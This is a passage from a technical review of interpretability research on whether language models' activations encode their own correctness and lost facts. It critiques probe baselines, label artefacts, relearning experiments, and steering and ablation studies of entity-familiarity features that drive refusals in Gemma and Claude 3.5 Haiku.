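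Given only the question, Llama was 77.6% accurate at predicting whether it would answer correctly, and Qwen was 78.2% accurate at predicting whether Llama would. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no special information about their own correctness. But Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would be about as accurate as either model. If neither model beats this baseline, their similar scores are weak evidence about self-knowledge. Comparing their AUROCs would be better.

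When the predictors also saw the answer, Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, because a model that knows the correct answer can grade the answer it is shown.

They then trained a single Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models. Given the question and answer, it predicted the original Qwen3-8B's successes with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's record. The shared predictor had about eight times as many training examples, which probably explains some of its lead. In a version given only the question and the chosen option, removing the name of the model that had answered lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847, so most of what the predictor had learnt applied to all the models.

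This is useful for anyone who needs reliable confidence scores. It is less informative about whether a model has private information before it answers, because the predictor could check a finished answer. Fine-tuning also changed the model itself, as in Kadavath and colleagues' study.

#### Why agreement between models hides the difference

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues argue that comparisons like these can miss private information. They gave questions to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B and recorded which ones each model answered correctly. To predict these results for each target model, they trained a self-probe on its own activations and external probes on the other models' activations. They took activations from the last token of the question at every fifth layer and averaged the AUROC over those layers. They repeated the comparison with a larger model,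 Qwen3 32B, and the figures below come from that version.

On the full test sets, the self-probes had no consistent advantage. For factual questions, Gemma's self-probe beat the best external probe by 0.017 to 0.021. For the other three models, the difference ranged from −0.014 to 0.002. Gemma's activations were also usually the best at predicting the other models' successes, so Gemma's lead may just mean that its activations represent questions better in general.

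However, any two of the original three models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. This agreement can hide private information. Suppose we want to predict which of 100 questions model A gets right. A's activations contain a noisy signal that is correct for 80% of questions of every kind. Model B's activations contain a perfect signal of B's own success and nothing about A.

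| Result | Questions | Self-probe on A is correct | External probe on B is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 40 | 32 | 40 |
| Both models wrong | 40 | 32 | 40 |
| Only A right | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Only B right | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| All questions | 100 | 80 | 80 |

The two probes have the same overall accuracy, although only the self-probe has any information about A. The external probe does well because A and B usually succeed on the same questions. On the 20 questions where only one model succeeds, the self-probe is correct for 16 and the external probe for none.

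Ashuach and colleagues therefore kept the probes they had trained on all questions but scored them only on the disagreements. Training new probes on the disagreements would have created a different shortcut, because in that subset A is right exactly when B is wrong. In the example, a new probe on B's activations could reverse B's signal and get all 20 questions right without any information about A.

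The next table shows how far the self-probe's AUROC exceeded that of the best external probe when the models disagreed.

| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.015 | −0.009 |

The first three columns cover factual questions, and nine of their twelve differences are statistically significant. Most lie between 0.015 and 0.034. They are larger, up to 0.081, when each probe uses its best layer instead of the average. The self-probe has no advantage on MATH. On GSM1K, a set of school maths problems, external probes mostly did better, although each pair of the smaller models had only about 140 to 220 disagreements.

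In factual tasks, the advantage was close to zero in the early layers and became reliably positive at about layer 10 to 15. This fits the idea that the advantage depends on what each model retrieves from memory. The difficulty of a maths problem may depend more on its structure, which any model can represent.

#### How much the self-probes detect

A self-probe can outperform an external probe even if the model's activations contain no information about its own success. In the invented example, if A's activations contained no such signal, a self-probe would have to guess and would get about 10 of the 20 disagreements right. The external probe would get none right, because it relies on B's success, which is the opposite of A's on these questions. We therefore also need to know whether the self-probe beats chance.

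The paper's charts show these scores, and its table of leads gives enough information to estimate them. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the self-probe's lead of 0.034 is 6.8% of the distance between the best external probe and a perfect score of 1. That distance is 0.034 ÷ 0.068 = 0.50, which puts the external probe at about 0.50 and the self-probe at about 0.53. The same calculation for the other factual results gives self-probe AUROCs of roughly 0.49 to 0.57, compared with 0.71 to 0.80 on the full test sets. With each probe at its best layer, the self-probes reach about 0.53 to 0.61 on the disagreements.

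The self-probes detect something specific to their own models, but this signal is very weak on the questions where models disagree, which are the ones that matter most. Some of this weakness is expected. Models tend to disagree on borderline questions, where small differences can decide whether an answer is right, and a probe trained on all questions mostly learns which questions are hard for models in general.

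Ashuach and colleagues argued against question difficulty as an explanation for the self-probes' lead, since it should hurt both kinds of probe equally. But selecting questions that produce disagreement hurts external probes in a way that doesn't affect self-probes, so this argument doesn't establish how much of the lead comes from the target model.

The researchers also tested how much of the signal comes from names and topics. They reduced each question to a list of its names and nouns, introduced by "This text discusses", and trained new probes to predict success on the original question. These probes kept 54% of the original advantage over chance on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA. Much of an ordinary self-probe's success therefore doesn't require the model to process what the question asks.

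### Uncertainty that the output already shows

Even a signal specific to one model may be visible without a probe. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B logical premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to reply YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others contained a single change that made it invalid. The model replied YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

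A linear probe on the model's activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on logical structures absent from its training data. The output margin, the logit for YES minus the logit for NO, had an AUROC of 0.887 without any training, so the probe's score alone doesn't show that the model had knowledge it was hiding.

A model can give valid conclusions higher margins than invalid ones and still answer YES to all of them. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4 and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. The model answers YES to all four because every margin is above zero, but a threshold of 3.5 would make every answer correct. In Qwen3-0.6B, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Choosing a new threshold on some logical structures and applying it to others raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in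 the prompt had almost the same effect, mostly by moving the margins towards zero.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of output margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage over margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

By 8 billion parameters, the probe adds only 0.008. The 8B model's written answers were less accurate than the 4B model's mainly because 113 of the 8B model's answers contained neither YES nor NO, which is a failure to follow the format rather than a lack of knowledge.

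The gap was larger in another task, where the 0.6B model had to check where an ant would end up after two or three moves on a grid. The margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe had 0.704, so the activations held information that hadn't fully reached the output. With four to six moves, both were close to chance (0.538 and 0.581), which suggests that the model had barely worked out the answer.

These experiments test logical verification, so they bear only indirectly on factual recall. Their prompts contain the conclusion to be judged, and its validity doesn't depend on the model. A recall probe instead predicts whether a particular model will produce an answer that isn't in the prompt. Open questions also have no fixed pair of answers like YES and NO, so researchers usually measure the probability of the answer or of its first token instead of the margin between two answers.

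For facts, the evidence on output scores is mixed. The answer's probability did worse than a probe on Cheang and colleagues' associated errors, but confidence over whole answers beat Roy and colleagues' probes in most models. Seo and colleagues show that the prompt also matters. If a model can begin its answer with "The" or by repeating the name in the question, the first token may have a high probability whatever the model knows. They therefore told Llama 3 8B to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. The probe did much better than this score on familiar ParaRel subjects, with an AUROC of 0.888 against 0.692, but slightly worse on new subjects, with 0.703 against 0.731. The score probably carries over to new subjects partly because a single number can't encode much about the subject of a question.

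Output baselines should use information from the same point as the probe. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) describes one baseline that averages uncertainty over up to 20 generated tokens and another that draws three more answers and counts how many agree with the original. Both are reasonable ways to detect mistakes, but they use text the model hasn't yet written at the end of the prompt. For a probe applied there, the fair comparison is the probability of the first answer token.

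Another output that can explain a probe's success is the model's judgement of its own answer. Models usually endorse their correct answers and reject their wrong ones, so a probe trained on correctness could learn to detect either correctness or the model's judgement. To separate the two, Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked four models whether they believed their own answers to maths and film questions, then examined the cases where a model confidently rejected a correct answer or endorsed a wrong one.

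Lu trained difference-of-means probes on correctness in one subject and tested them on the other. In all eight comparisons, the probes tended to score wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected. The signal that carried over between subjects therefore matched the model's opinion of an answer more closely than the answer's truth. These probes read the last token of a finished answer, and because the cases were selected, they provide little evidence of how often such conflicts occur. But a similar problem could affect probes that read the model before it answers, which may detect that the model is about to be confident rather than right.

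### Labels that create a false signal

All these baselines assume that the answers were graded correctly. Villuri and colleagues found that poor labels can make a probe look successful. They asked models to write logical conclusions in their own words and at first marked a conclusion as correct if it shared enough keywords with the reference. Probes on the activations predicted these labels for new problems with an AUROC of 0.856. A classifier that used only ten features of the written answer, such as its length and whether it looked complete, reached 0.870.

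The labels came from a keyword rule, and longer answers have more chances to include the right keywords, so the labels partly measured length. Activations contain information about the length and form of an answer, and a probe can use it to predict the labels without detecting any knowledge. Testing on new problems doesn't reveal the mistake, because the keyword rule's labels depend on the same features there.

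The researchers then had two strong language models judge the answers. The share marked correct under a strict standard fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. For the 4B model, the ten features now did much better than the probe, with AUROCs of 0.947 under the strict standard and 0.970 under a lenient one, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the probe. The models being tested often failed by writing fragments or unfinished conclusions, so their mistakes were easy to see in the text. Four measures of problem difficulty also beat every probe on new problems when the predictions were made before the model wrote anything. Villuri and colleagues conclude that this kind of experiment can't show what the activations add, not that the activations contain no information.

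Factual datasets have similar faults. According to Seo and colleagues, ParaRel lists only "physics" as the correct answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. If this happens often, a probe can raise its score by learning that answers to questions about fields of work tend to be marked wrong.

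Length limits can also distort labels. When Kirin let Ouro-RLTT write up to 224 tokens for each school maths problem, 60.6% of its answers counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grading program could read were correct. Many of the answers marked wrong under the shorter limit were unfinished solutions, so a probe trained on those labels would partly have predicted which solutions would be long.

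An artefact that affects every model in the same way can also hide knowledge specific to one of them, because it makes the models appear to agree more than they do. For instance, under Tamoyan and colleagues' top-500 rule, any model that writes numbers one digit at a time probably counts as knowing nearly every release year. An external probe could then predict those labels as well as a self-probe, regardless of what either model knew about the films.

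## Telling a lost fact from one the model fails to select

The label "forgotten" covers failures with different causes. Suppose a model completes "The director of *Inception* is" with "Steven Spielberg" instead of "Christopher Nolan". It may never have learnt the fact, or it may have learnt it and lost it during later training. It may still store the fact but need a different prompt to retrieve it. Or a probe may find "Christopher" in the model's activations at "is", even though the model gives "Steven" a higher logit.

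| Case | Evidence that identifies it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned | The fact is missing from the training data, or researchers invented it | A search of the data can miss a paraphrase |
| Learned and later overwritten | An earlier copy of the model answered correctly, and the current one fails every prompt and internal test | The tests may be too weak to find what remains |
| Stored but not retrieved under this prompt | The same model answers correctly with another prompt | The other prompt may make the answer easier to guess |
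| Decodable but outranked at the output | A probe finds the correct answer more often than a control does, but another token has the highest logit | The probe may have learnt which answers are common |

The cases can overlap, since the answer may still be decodable when a prompt fails to retrieve the fact. Tamoyan and colleagues' labels don't distinguish the four cases, so their "forgotten" class could include all of them.

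### Facts that another prompt retrieves

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for stored facts by recreating the context in which a model probably learnt them. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models each article's text up to the point where the answer appears. Each model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. If more than half of its gradable answers to either task were correct, the fact counted as encoded. To count as known, the fact had to pass the same threshold on four questions asked without the article. Two of these were reversed, because a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at that club.

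GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% of them without thinking first. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that models couldn't recall directly.

The scoring rule exaggerates this gap, because a model has to pass only one of two tests for encoding but all four for knowledge. A model that passed each test independently 90% of the time would be scored as encoding 99% of the facts and knowing 66%, even if the article made no difference. Results for the same fact are correlated, so the distortion is probably smaller. Multiple-choice results are better evidence for the retrieval explanation, because models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer but not when they only had to recognise it.

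### Scoring answers the model doesn't give

Gekhman and colleagues tested for hidden knowledge by scoring the same candidate answers in different ways. For each way of scoring, they compared K, the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer scores higher.

The researchers used three external scores, which depend only on the model's output probabilities: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). For the internal score, they trained a linear probe on activations from the question and a candidate answer together. They trained it on questions that were separate from the test questions and that the model could mostly answer, so that the activations would contain information about which answers were right.

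The internal K was higher than every external K for all three models and all four relations, with an average relative gap of 40% (for example, 0.70 compared with 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. P(True) was always the best external score, so models can often verify answers that they are unlikely to generate.

One example asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. BMW makes an engine called the B58. Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Probability ranked the correct candidate higher in three pairs, P(True) in five and the probe in all eight. But the question contains "Volvo", so this example is weak evidence that the model had stored the fact.

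The model never answered some questions correctly in 1,000 attempts. When the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates for these questions, the probe sometimes scored it above every wrong one. This happened in 9% of all questions, or 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

Some of these successes could be chance. If a question has 19 distinct wrong candidates, a random ranking puts the correct answer first 5% of the time. The model failed all 1,000 attempts on 56% of the questions, so the probe succeeded on about 16% of those. That is well above 5%, and 1,000 attempts at an obscure question probably produce more than 19 different wrong answers, which would make the chance rate even lower. The probe might also favor the added answer simply because the model didn't generate it. Adding a wrong answer that the model never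 generated would test this.

Even if the probe passes this test, it shows that the model can recognise the correct answer, not that it can recall it, because the probe reads the activations after the model has processed that answer. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 generated raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answers that the model had never generated to the candidates raised it to 32.0%.

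Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, used two linear probes on the same activations. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose. If the knowledge probe is more accurate than the model, the activations may contain knowledge that the model doesn't use. The table shows the knowledge probe's advantage over the model in percentage points.

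| Questions | Qwen2.5 7B accuracy | Probe's advantage | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Probe's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |
| BBQ, age stereotypes | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 |
| MMLU, humanities | 59.9% | +2.6 | 58.6% | +3.4 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 78.8% | +0.2 | 74.0% | −0.6 |
| MMLU, science and maths | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |

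The large gaps between the probe's accuracy and Llama's are on BBQ and TruthfulQA, rather than on ordinary knowledge questions. In BBQ, "undetermined" is the correct option about half the time, but Llama rarely chose it. A probe trained on the correct options can learn to choose "undetermined" more often without finding any stored fact. On TruthfulQA, the probe may likewise learn what kind of option tends to be correct.

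The near-zero gaps on most knowledge tests don't contradict Gekhman and colleagues' findings. Multiple choice supplies the correct answer, so the model doesn't have to generate it, and the questions are probably less obscure than theirs.

### Correct tokens that lose at the output

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for the correct answer before the model had written anything. They tested eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 PopQA questions each. They counted a failure when the first token of the correct answer didn't have the highest logit among tokens containing a letter or digit. Each model failed on 358 to 426 questions. The figures here come from the revised paper, which corrects an error in how the first version processed the final activations.

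Their trained probe scores how well an intermediate activation matches a candidate token, so unlike an ordinary linear probe, it can test for a different token in each prompt. They called a failure readable if the correct token scored higher than all the comparison tokens, up to eight tokens that begin other answers to the same relation.

The probe could read the correct token in 27–31% of failures, compared with 10–15% for a control probe trained on random labels. The control did about as well as guessing among nine candidates, which would succeed 11% of the time. But whether an answer counts as decodable depends heavily on the method. Two other methods of decoding the activations often picked out different failures, and all three agreed on only 10–16%.

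The control also doesn't rule out a possible shortcut. The real probe can learn that some answers are common for a relation, a pattern that the control's random labels remove. Giving a classifier only the relation and the candidate tokens would show how much of the 27–31% comes from this shortcut.

#### Raising the correct token's support

The researchers then edited the final activation. A token's logit is

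logit = support × length of the token's output vector,

where support measures how far the activation points in that token's direction. For each failure, they moved the activation along the correct token's direction until its support reached the median for the model's correct answers.

In an invented example, "Christopher" has a support of 3 and a vector of length 2, so its logit is 6. "Steven" has a logit of 9. Raising the support for "Christopher" to 5 raises its logit to 10. This may also raise the logit of "Steven" to 9.8, because the two directions overlap, but "Christopher" now has the higher logit.

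This edit recovered the first token in 83–92% of failures, while a random move of the same size recovered at most 0.6%. In separate tests of five Qwen3 models, recovery ranged from 47% at 0.6 billion parameters to 85% at 14 billion.

These results don't prove that the models knew the answers, because the researchers used the correct answer to choose the direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether a token is correct. Raising the support for "Ridley" to the same level would probably make the model begin its answer with "Ridley", although Ridley Scott didn't direct *Inception*. The random control shows that the direction matters, but it doesn't test whether the same method can produce wrong answers. Directions for wrong answers to the same relation would be a better control.

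The researchers used the logit lens, which treats an intermediate activation as a final one, to decide whether the correct answer was already readable in each failure. They paired readable and unreadable failures in which the correct token trailed by a similar amount. In all eight models, the edit recovered the readable failures less often, by 7 to 16 percentage points. We would expect the opposite if the edit worked by releasing knowledge.

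After the edit, only 31–38% of full answers were correct. Some of these may depend little on stored knowledge, because "Christopher" is a strong hint and some answers may be only one token long. In the Qwen3 models, 21–37% of full answers were correct with the edit, compared with 1.5–5.0% without it under the same restriction on the first token.

#### Copying activations between prompts

Ruscio and Thompson provide better evidence of stored facts. They used questions that a model answered correctly under one prompt format but not under another. About three quarters of the way through the network, they copied the last token's activation from the successful prompt into the failing one and let the remaining layers run. This recovered the answer's first token in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when the activation came from a successful prompt about a different fact.

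Here the model produced the correct answer itself, although it may have guessed. The result also links two of the cases, since a prompt can fail by giving too little support to an answer the model can produce in another format. The researchers found only 18 to 45 such pairs per model, so formatting probably explains a small share of the failures.

### Following facts through later training

These tests all examine a finished model, so they can't identify lost facts. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) added documents at known points during the pretraining of an OLMo 2 model and measured their effect on the model's predictions at later checkpoints. After 1,000–2,000 updates, 68% of the peak effect remained, falling to 39% after 4,000–6,000 updates and 19% after 12,000–16,000. Yet at the end of training, early and late additions were about equally detectable, so testing only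 the finished model would misleadingly suggest that it had forgotten nothing. These figures describe the predictability of whole documents, not recall of individual facts.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When they taught each fact by repeating a single statement of it, the model later answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly.

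They also tracked the log-probability of a sentence stating each fact. The share of the original gain that remains is

(current log-probability − original) ÷ (log-probability just after learning − original).

In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact taught by repetition when tested after the final fact. Even so, a median of 69% of the training's effect on the model's predictions remained. Some of that 69% may come from practice with the format, because later training on similar sentences could make any such statement more likely. Tracking invented facts that the model was never taught would measure this.

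#### Hidden facts and eroded facts

A sudden drop in recall doesn't necessarily mean the facts are gone. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) described an early collapse in recall during fine-tuning as erased knowledge. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) found that recall can collapse and then partly recover while the model is still training only on new facts.

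One explanation is that fine-tuning on new facts causes two kinds of change. Early on, the new facts push the activations for all the old facts in a shared direction. This favours the new answers but mostly preserves the differences between old facts, so the old facts are hidden rather than erased. Smaller changes specific to each fact build up more slowly and cause lasting loss. In a small transformer trained on invented biographies, subtracting the shared change from the logits removed the early collapse in recall and left only the slow decline.

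Another experiment tested OLMo 2 1B on facts it had known before fine-tuning. Removing the largest single direction from each weight update restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This is stronger evidence of stored knowledge than raising the correct token's support, because the edit doesn't use the old facts' answers. But the experiment covers only one pretrained model.

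In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar delay between changes in output and changes in activations. They trained a small model on English and French, then only on English. It largely stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only after that. The model relearned French almost immediately if retrained before this deterioration, but much more slowly if retrained after it.

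In a separate experiment with an artificial grammar, Luo and colleagues used linear probes to confirm that the model's representations deteriorated later than its output changed. The time until the output changed was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until the representations deteriorated was inversely proportional to its square. Neither experiment tested individual facts.

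Even replacing a fact may not remove it completely. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight models invented facts and then trained them on different answers. The models switched to generating the new answer but often accepted both the old and the new as correct. After training on unrelated facts, they could also recognise the original answers for longer than they could produce them. A model can therefore appear to have lost a fact in one test and still show traces of it in another.

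### Lost facts and facts the model never learned

A trace of a fact suggests that a model has retained it only if the trace is stronger than in a model that never learned the fact. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) shows this problem in image classifiers. After researchers made a model "unlearn" a class of images, a linear probe could still identify that class. But a probe could also identify it in a model retrained without those images, presumably because features learned from other images were enough.

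Unlearning studies need the same comparison. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained decoders that recovered supposedly unlearned answers from hidden states. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) found that, after unlearning, its internal readout for the unlearned items fell to the level of unknown items. The methods differ, so one may detect information that the other misses, or the trained decoders may supply some of the information themselves.

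Searching the training data helps identify facts the model never saw. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *LUMOS* for OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They distinguished wrong answers about material in the data from wrong answers about later events. For the 7B model, linear probes predicted whether answers were correct with scores of 80 to 83 for seen material and 61 to 64 for unseen material. But the researchers didn't train a probe to separate the two kinds of wrong answer, or check whether the model had ever answered the seen questions correctly.

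They also compare a probe score of 84% with an accuracy of 54% for entities that appeared only once in the data, and conclude that the model encodes facts it fails to express. The comparison doesn't support this, because a probe can correctly predict that an answer is wrong even if the activations don't encode the right one.

*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) provides the closest comparison of lost and never-learned facts. Zhou taught Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts, for example that Myrorak's element is zoridium. For the control, the model saw "Myrorak" and "zoridium" in separate sentences but never in a sentence that linked them. Zhou taught each fact in one run and used it as a control in another, so differences in difficulty between facts cancelled out.

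Zhou then trained both versions on other facts for 100 steps before teaching them the correct link. The version that had learned the link before needed about 0.69 fewer updates, which is about 18% of the median 3.7 to 4.0 updates needed to learn a new fact from scratch. Teaching a wrong answer first gave no detectable advantage, which suggests that the model relearned faster because it had learned the specific link before, not because it had practiced with the question.

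The forgetting was only partial, since the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.5 times as high as in the control when relearning began. The relearning advantage remained after two statistical adjustments for this difference, but they can't rule out every effect of the remaining knowledge. Zhou also didn't use a probe.

#### The experiment that is missing

No one appears to have used a linear probe to separate facts that a language model has lost from facts it never learned. Tamoyan and colleagues' probes on Pythia checkpoints measured overall accuracy, so they didn't identify which facts the model had learned and then lost.

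Zhou's design would be a good starting point. Researchers would teach each invented fact to one copy of a model and use it as a control in another, then give both copies the same further training. They would keep the facts that the model could recall just after learning them but can't recall under several prompts after the further training. They would match these with facts the model never learned, choosing ones where it gives the correct answer a similar probability. Otherwise, the probe might only detect what the model's output already shows.

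One linear probe would then use the activations at the end of each prompt to predict whether the model had ever learned the fact, with different entities in the training and test sets. With 192 facts in each group, an AUROC at chance level would have a standard error of about 0.03, so the experiment could detect an AUROC of around 0.6. The model would also need to be trained on the names and answers from both groups at the same points in training. Otherwise, the probe could succeed by detecting when the model was last trained on a name, because *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that activations linearly encode the order of a model's training data.

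A score above chance would show a trace of past learning, but the correct answer might still be gone. To test for the answer, researchers could train a second probe, using only facts the model still recalls, to choose among the eight possible answers to each relation. They would then apply it to lost and never-learned facts. If the activations held no information about the answer, this probe should be right about one time in eight. If it did better on lost facts than on never-learned ones, the activations would still contain some of the lost answers.

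## Testing whether the model acts on the signal

Finding information in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. Suppose an activation vector has only two numbers. The first is high for known facts and low for forgotten ones, but the later layers use only the second. A probe that reads the first number would have an AUROC of 1, but setting that number to zero wouldn't change what the model writes.

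The same problem can occur when the model does use the information. If both numbers carry the signal, a probe may rely mostly on the first while the later layers rely on the second. Changing the activations along the probe's direction would then have little effect, even though the probe correctly predicts what the model will do.

### Steering and ablation

Researchers test whether a model uses a signal by changing its activations and watching its behaviour. Steering adds a direction d, with a length of 1, to the activation vector x:

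new x = x + αd,

where α sets the strength. Ablation removes whatever x contains of that direction:

new x = x − (x·d)d.

If x is (3,4) and d is (1,0), steering with α = 2 gives (5,4) and ablation gives (0,4). Neither changes the second number, so a model that uses only that number does not change its behavior.

If steering causes refusals, the direction can produce them, but the model may not normally rely on it, especially if the added vector is much larger than anything that occurs naturally. If ablation stops refusals, the model was probably relying on the direction. If refusals continue after ablation, the result is harder to interpret because the model may hold the same information in another direction or at another token.

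A large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model, so researchers repeat the experiment with random directions of equal length. This control can be too weak, because a random direction may not affect anything the model uses. In Gemma 2 2B, whose vectors have 2,304 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any given direction. Randomly chosen features from a sparse autoencoder are a stricter control, because they correspond to patterns that occur in real activations.

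### Entity features that control refusals

Ferrando and colleagues ran these tests on the features that mark names as familiar or unfamiliar. They labeled an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got none right. They then looked for features that were active at the end of the name for one group but not the other. In Gemma 2 2B, the features separated the two groups best around layer 9 of 26. The best known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and the best unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

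The features are imperfect detectors. On 283 songs released after the model's training data ended, the unknown-entity feature was active for 53% and the known-entity feature for 6%, so at least 41% activated neither. The researchers also checked whether the features simply respond to improbable tokens, and found a correlation with token probability of at most 0.07 in the three models they tested.

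They found the features in the base model but steered the chat version, which Google had fine-tuned to refuse some questions it can't answer. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100% in all four categories, well above the average for ten random features at the same layer and strength. They then ablated the feature by altering every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write in the unknown-entity direction. Refusals fell sharply, which suggests that the chat model normally relies on this direction to refuse.

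The figure of almost 100% is for entities the model didn't know. The evidence that steering also causes refusals about known entities comes from one example, in which Gemma 2 2B refused a question about a well-known basketball player, and from a test on Llama 3.1 8B, in which the unknown-entity feature increased refusals.

Steering in the other direction can make a model invent facts. Gemma normally refused a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but answered it with made-up details when the researchers added the known-entity feature. But overall, this feature reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama. The evidence that a signal of unfamiliarity causes refusals is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a signal of familiarity causes inventions.

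The steering was also very strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the activation vector itself. In one example, Gemma 2 2B said that Leo Barnhorst, a player it didn't know, was born in Berlin. It still answered "Germany" at a steering strength of 100, refused at 200, and produced garbled text from about 700. A strength of 200 is roughly the length of the original activation vector, so even the weakest steering that produced a refusal was a large change.

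#### How the features affect recall

The features may cause refusals by interfering with recall. The attention heads that extract attributes attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature at the name reduced this attention, even for known entities. Ferrando and colleagues compared this drop with the effect of each of ten random features. The drop was significantly larger in nine of the ten comparisons for Gemma 2 2B and in all ten for Llama 3.1 8B, but in only one for Gemma 2 9B. The second-best feature in Gemma 2 9B caused a significantly larger drop in nine comparisons.

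The model might refuse because the feature marks the name as unfamiliar, or because steering kept the attribute from reaching the end of the prompt. The refusal experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it steered both the name and the tokens after the question. Steering only the later tokens would leave the information at the name intact.

The researchers also asked the model whether it was sure it knew each entity, and measured the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No". Steering with the unknown-entity feature lowered this margin for known entities, and steering with the known-entity feature raised it slightly for unknown ones. Even without steering, the model favoured "Yes" for unknown entities. The features therefore somewhat influence what the model reports about its knowledge, but those reports are unreliable.

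All of these interventions concern entity familiarity. Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature more closely related to correct recall. In Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, the feature's activation just before the answer predicted whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.732. The feature was also active on text about undisclosed or unknown information. Their steering experiments used the entity features, so they didn't test whether the model acts on this one.

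### Refusal as the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Familiar names appear to work differently in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and pushes the model towards an apology. Features for familiar entities and known answers suppress this group. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "basketball" because his name activates the suppressing features. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, so the model declines to answer.

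Interventions support most of this account. Strengthening the known-answer features for Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them for Jordan sometimes made it produce words that suggested uncertainty. But activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the natural activations. The circuit is therefore probably only part of the mechanism.

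The same circuit can fail when the model knows a name but not the fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. His name weakly activated the known-entity and known-answer features, which suppressed the refusal. When researchers strongly inhibited those features, the model eventually refused. This is causal evidence that the model acted on a familiarity signal that was wrong about whether it knew this fact.

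### Confidence and the decision to abstain

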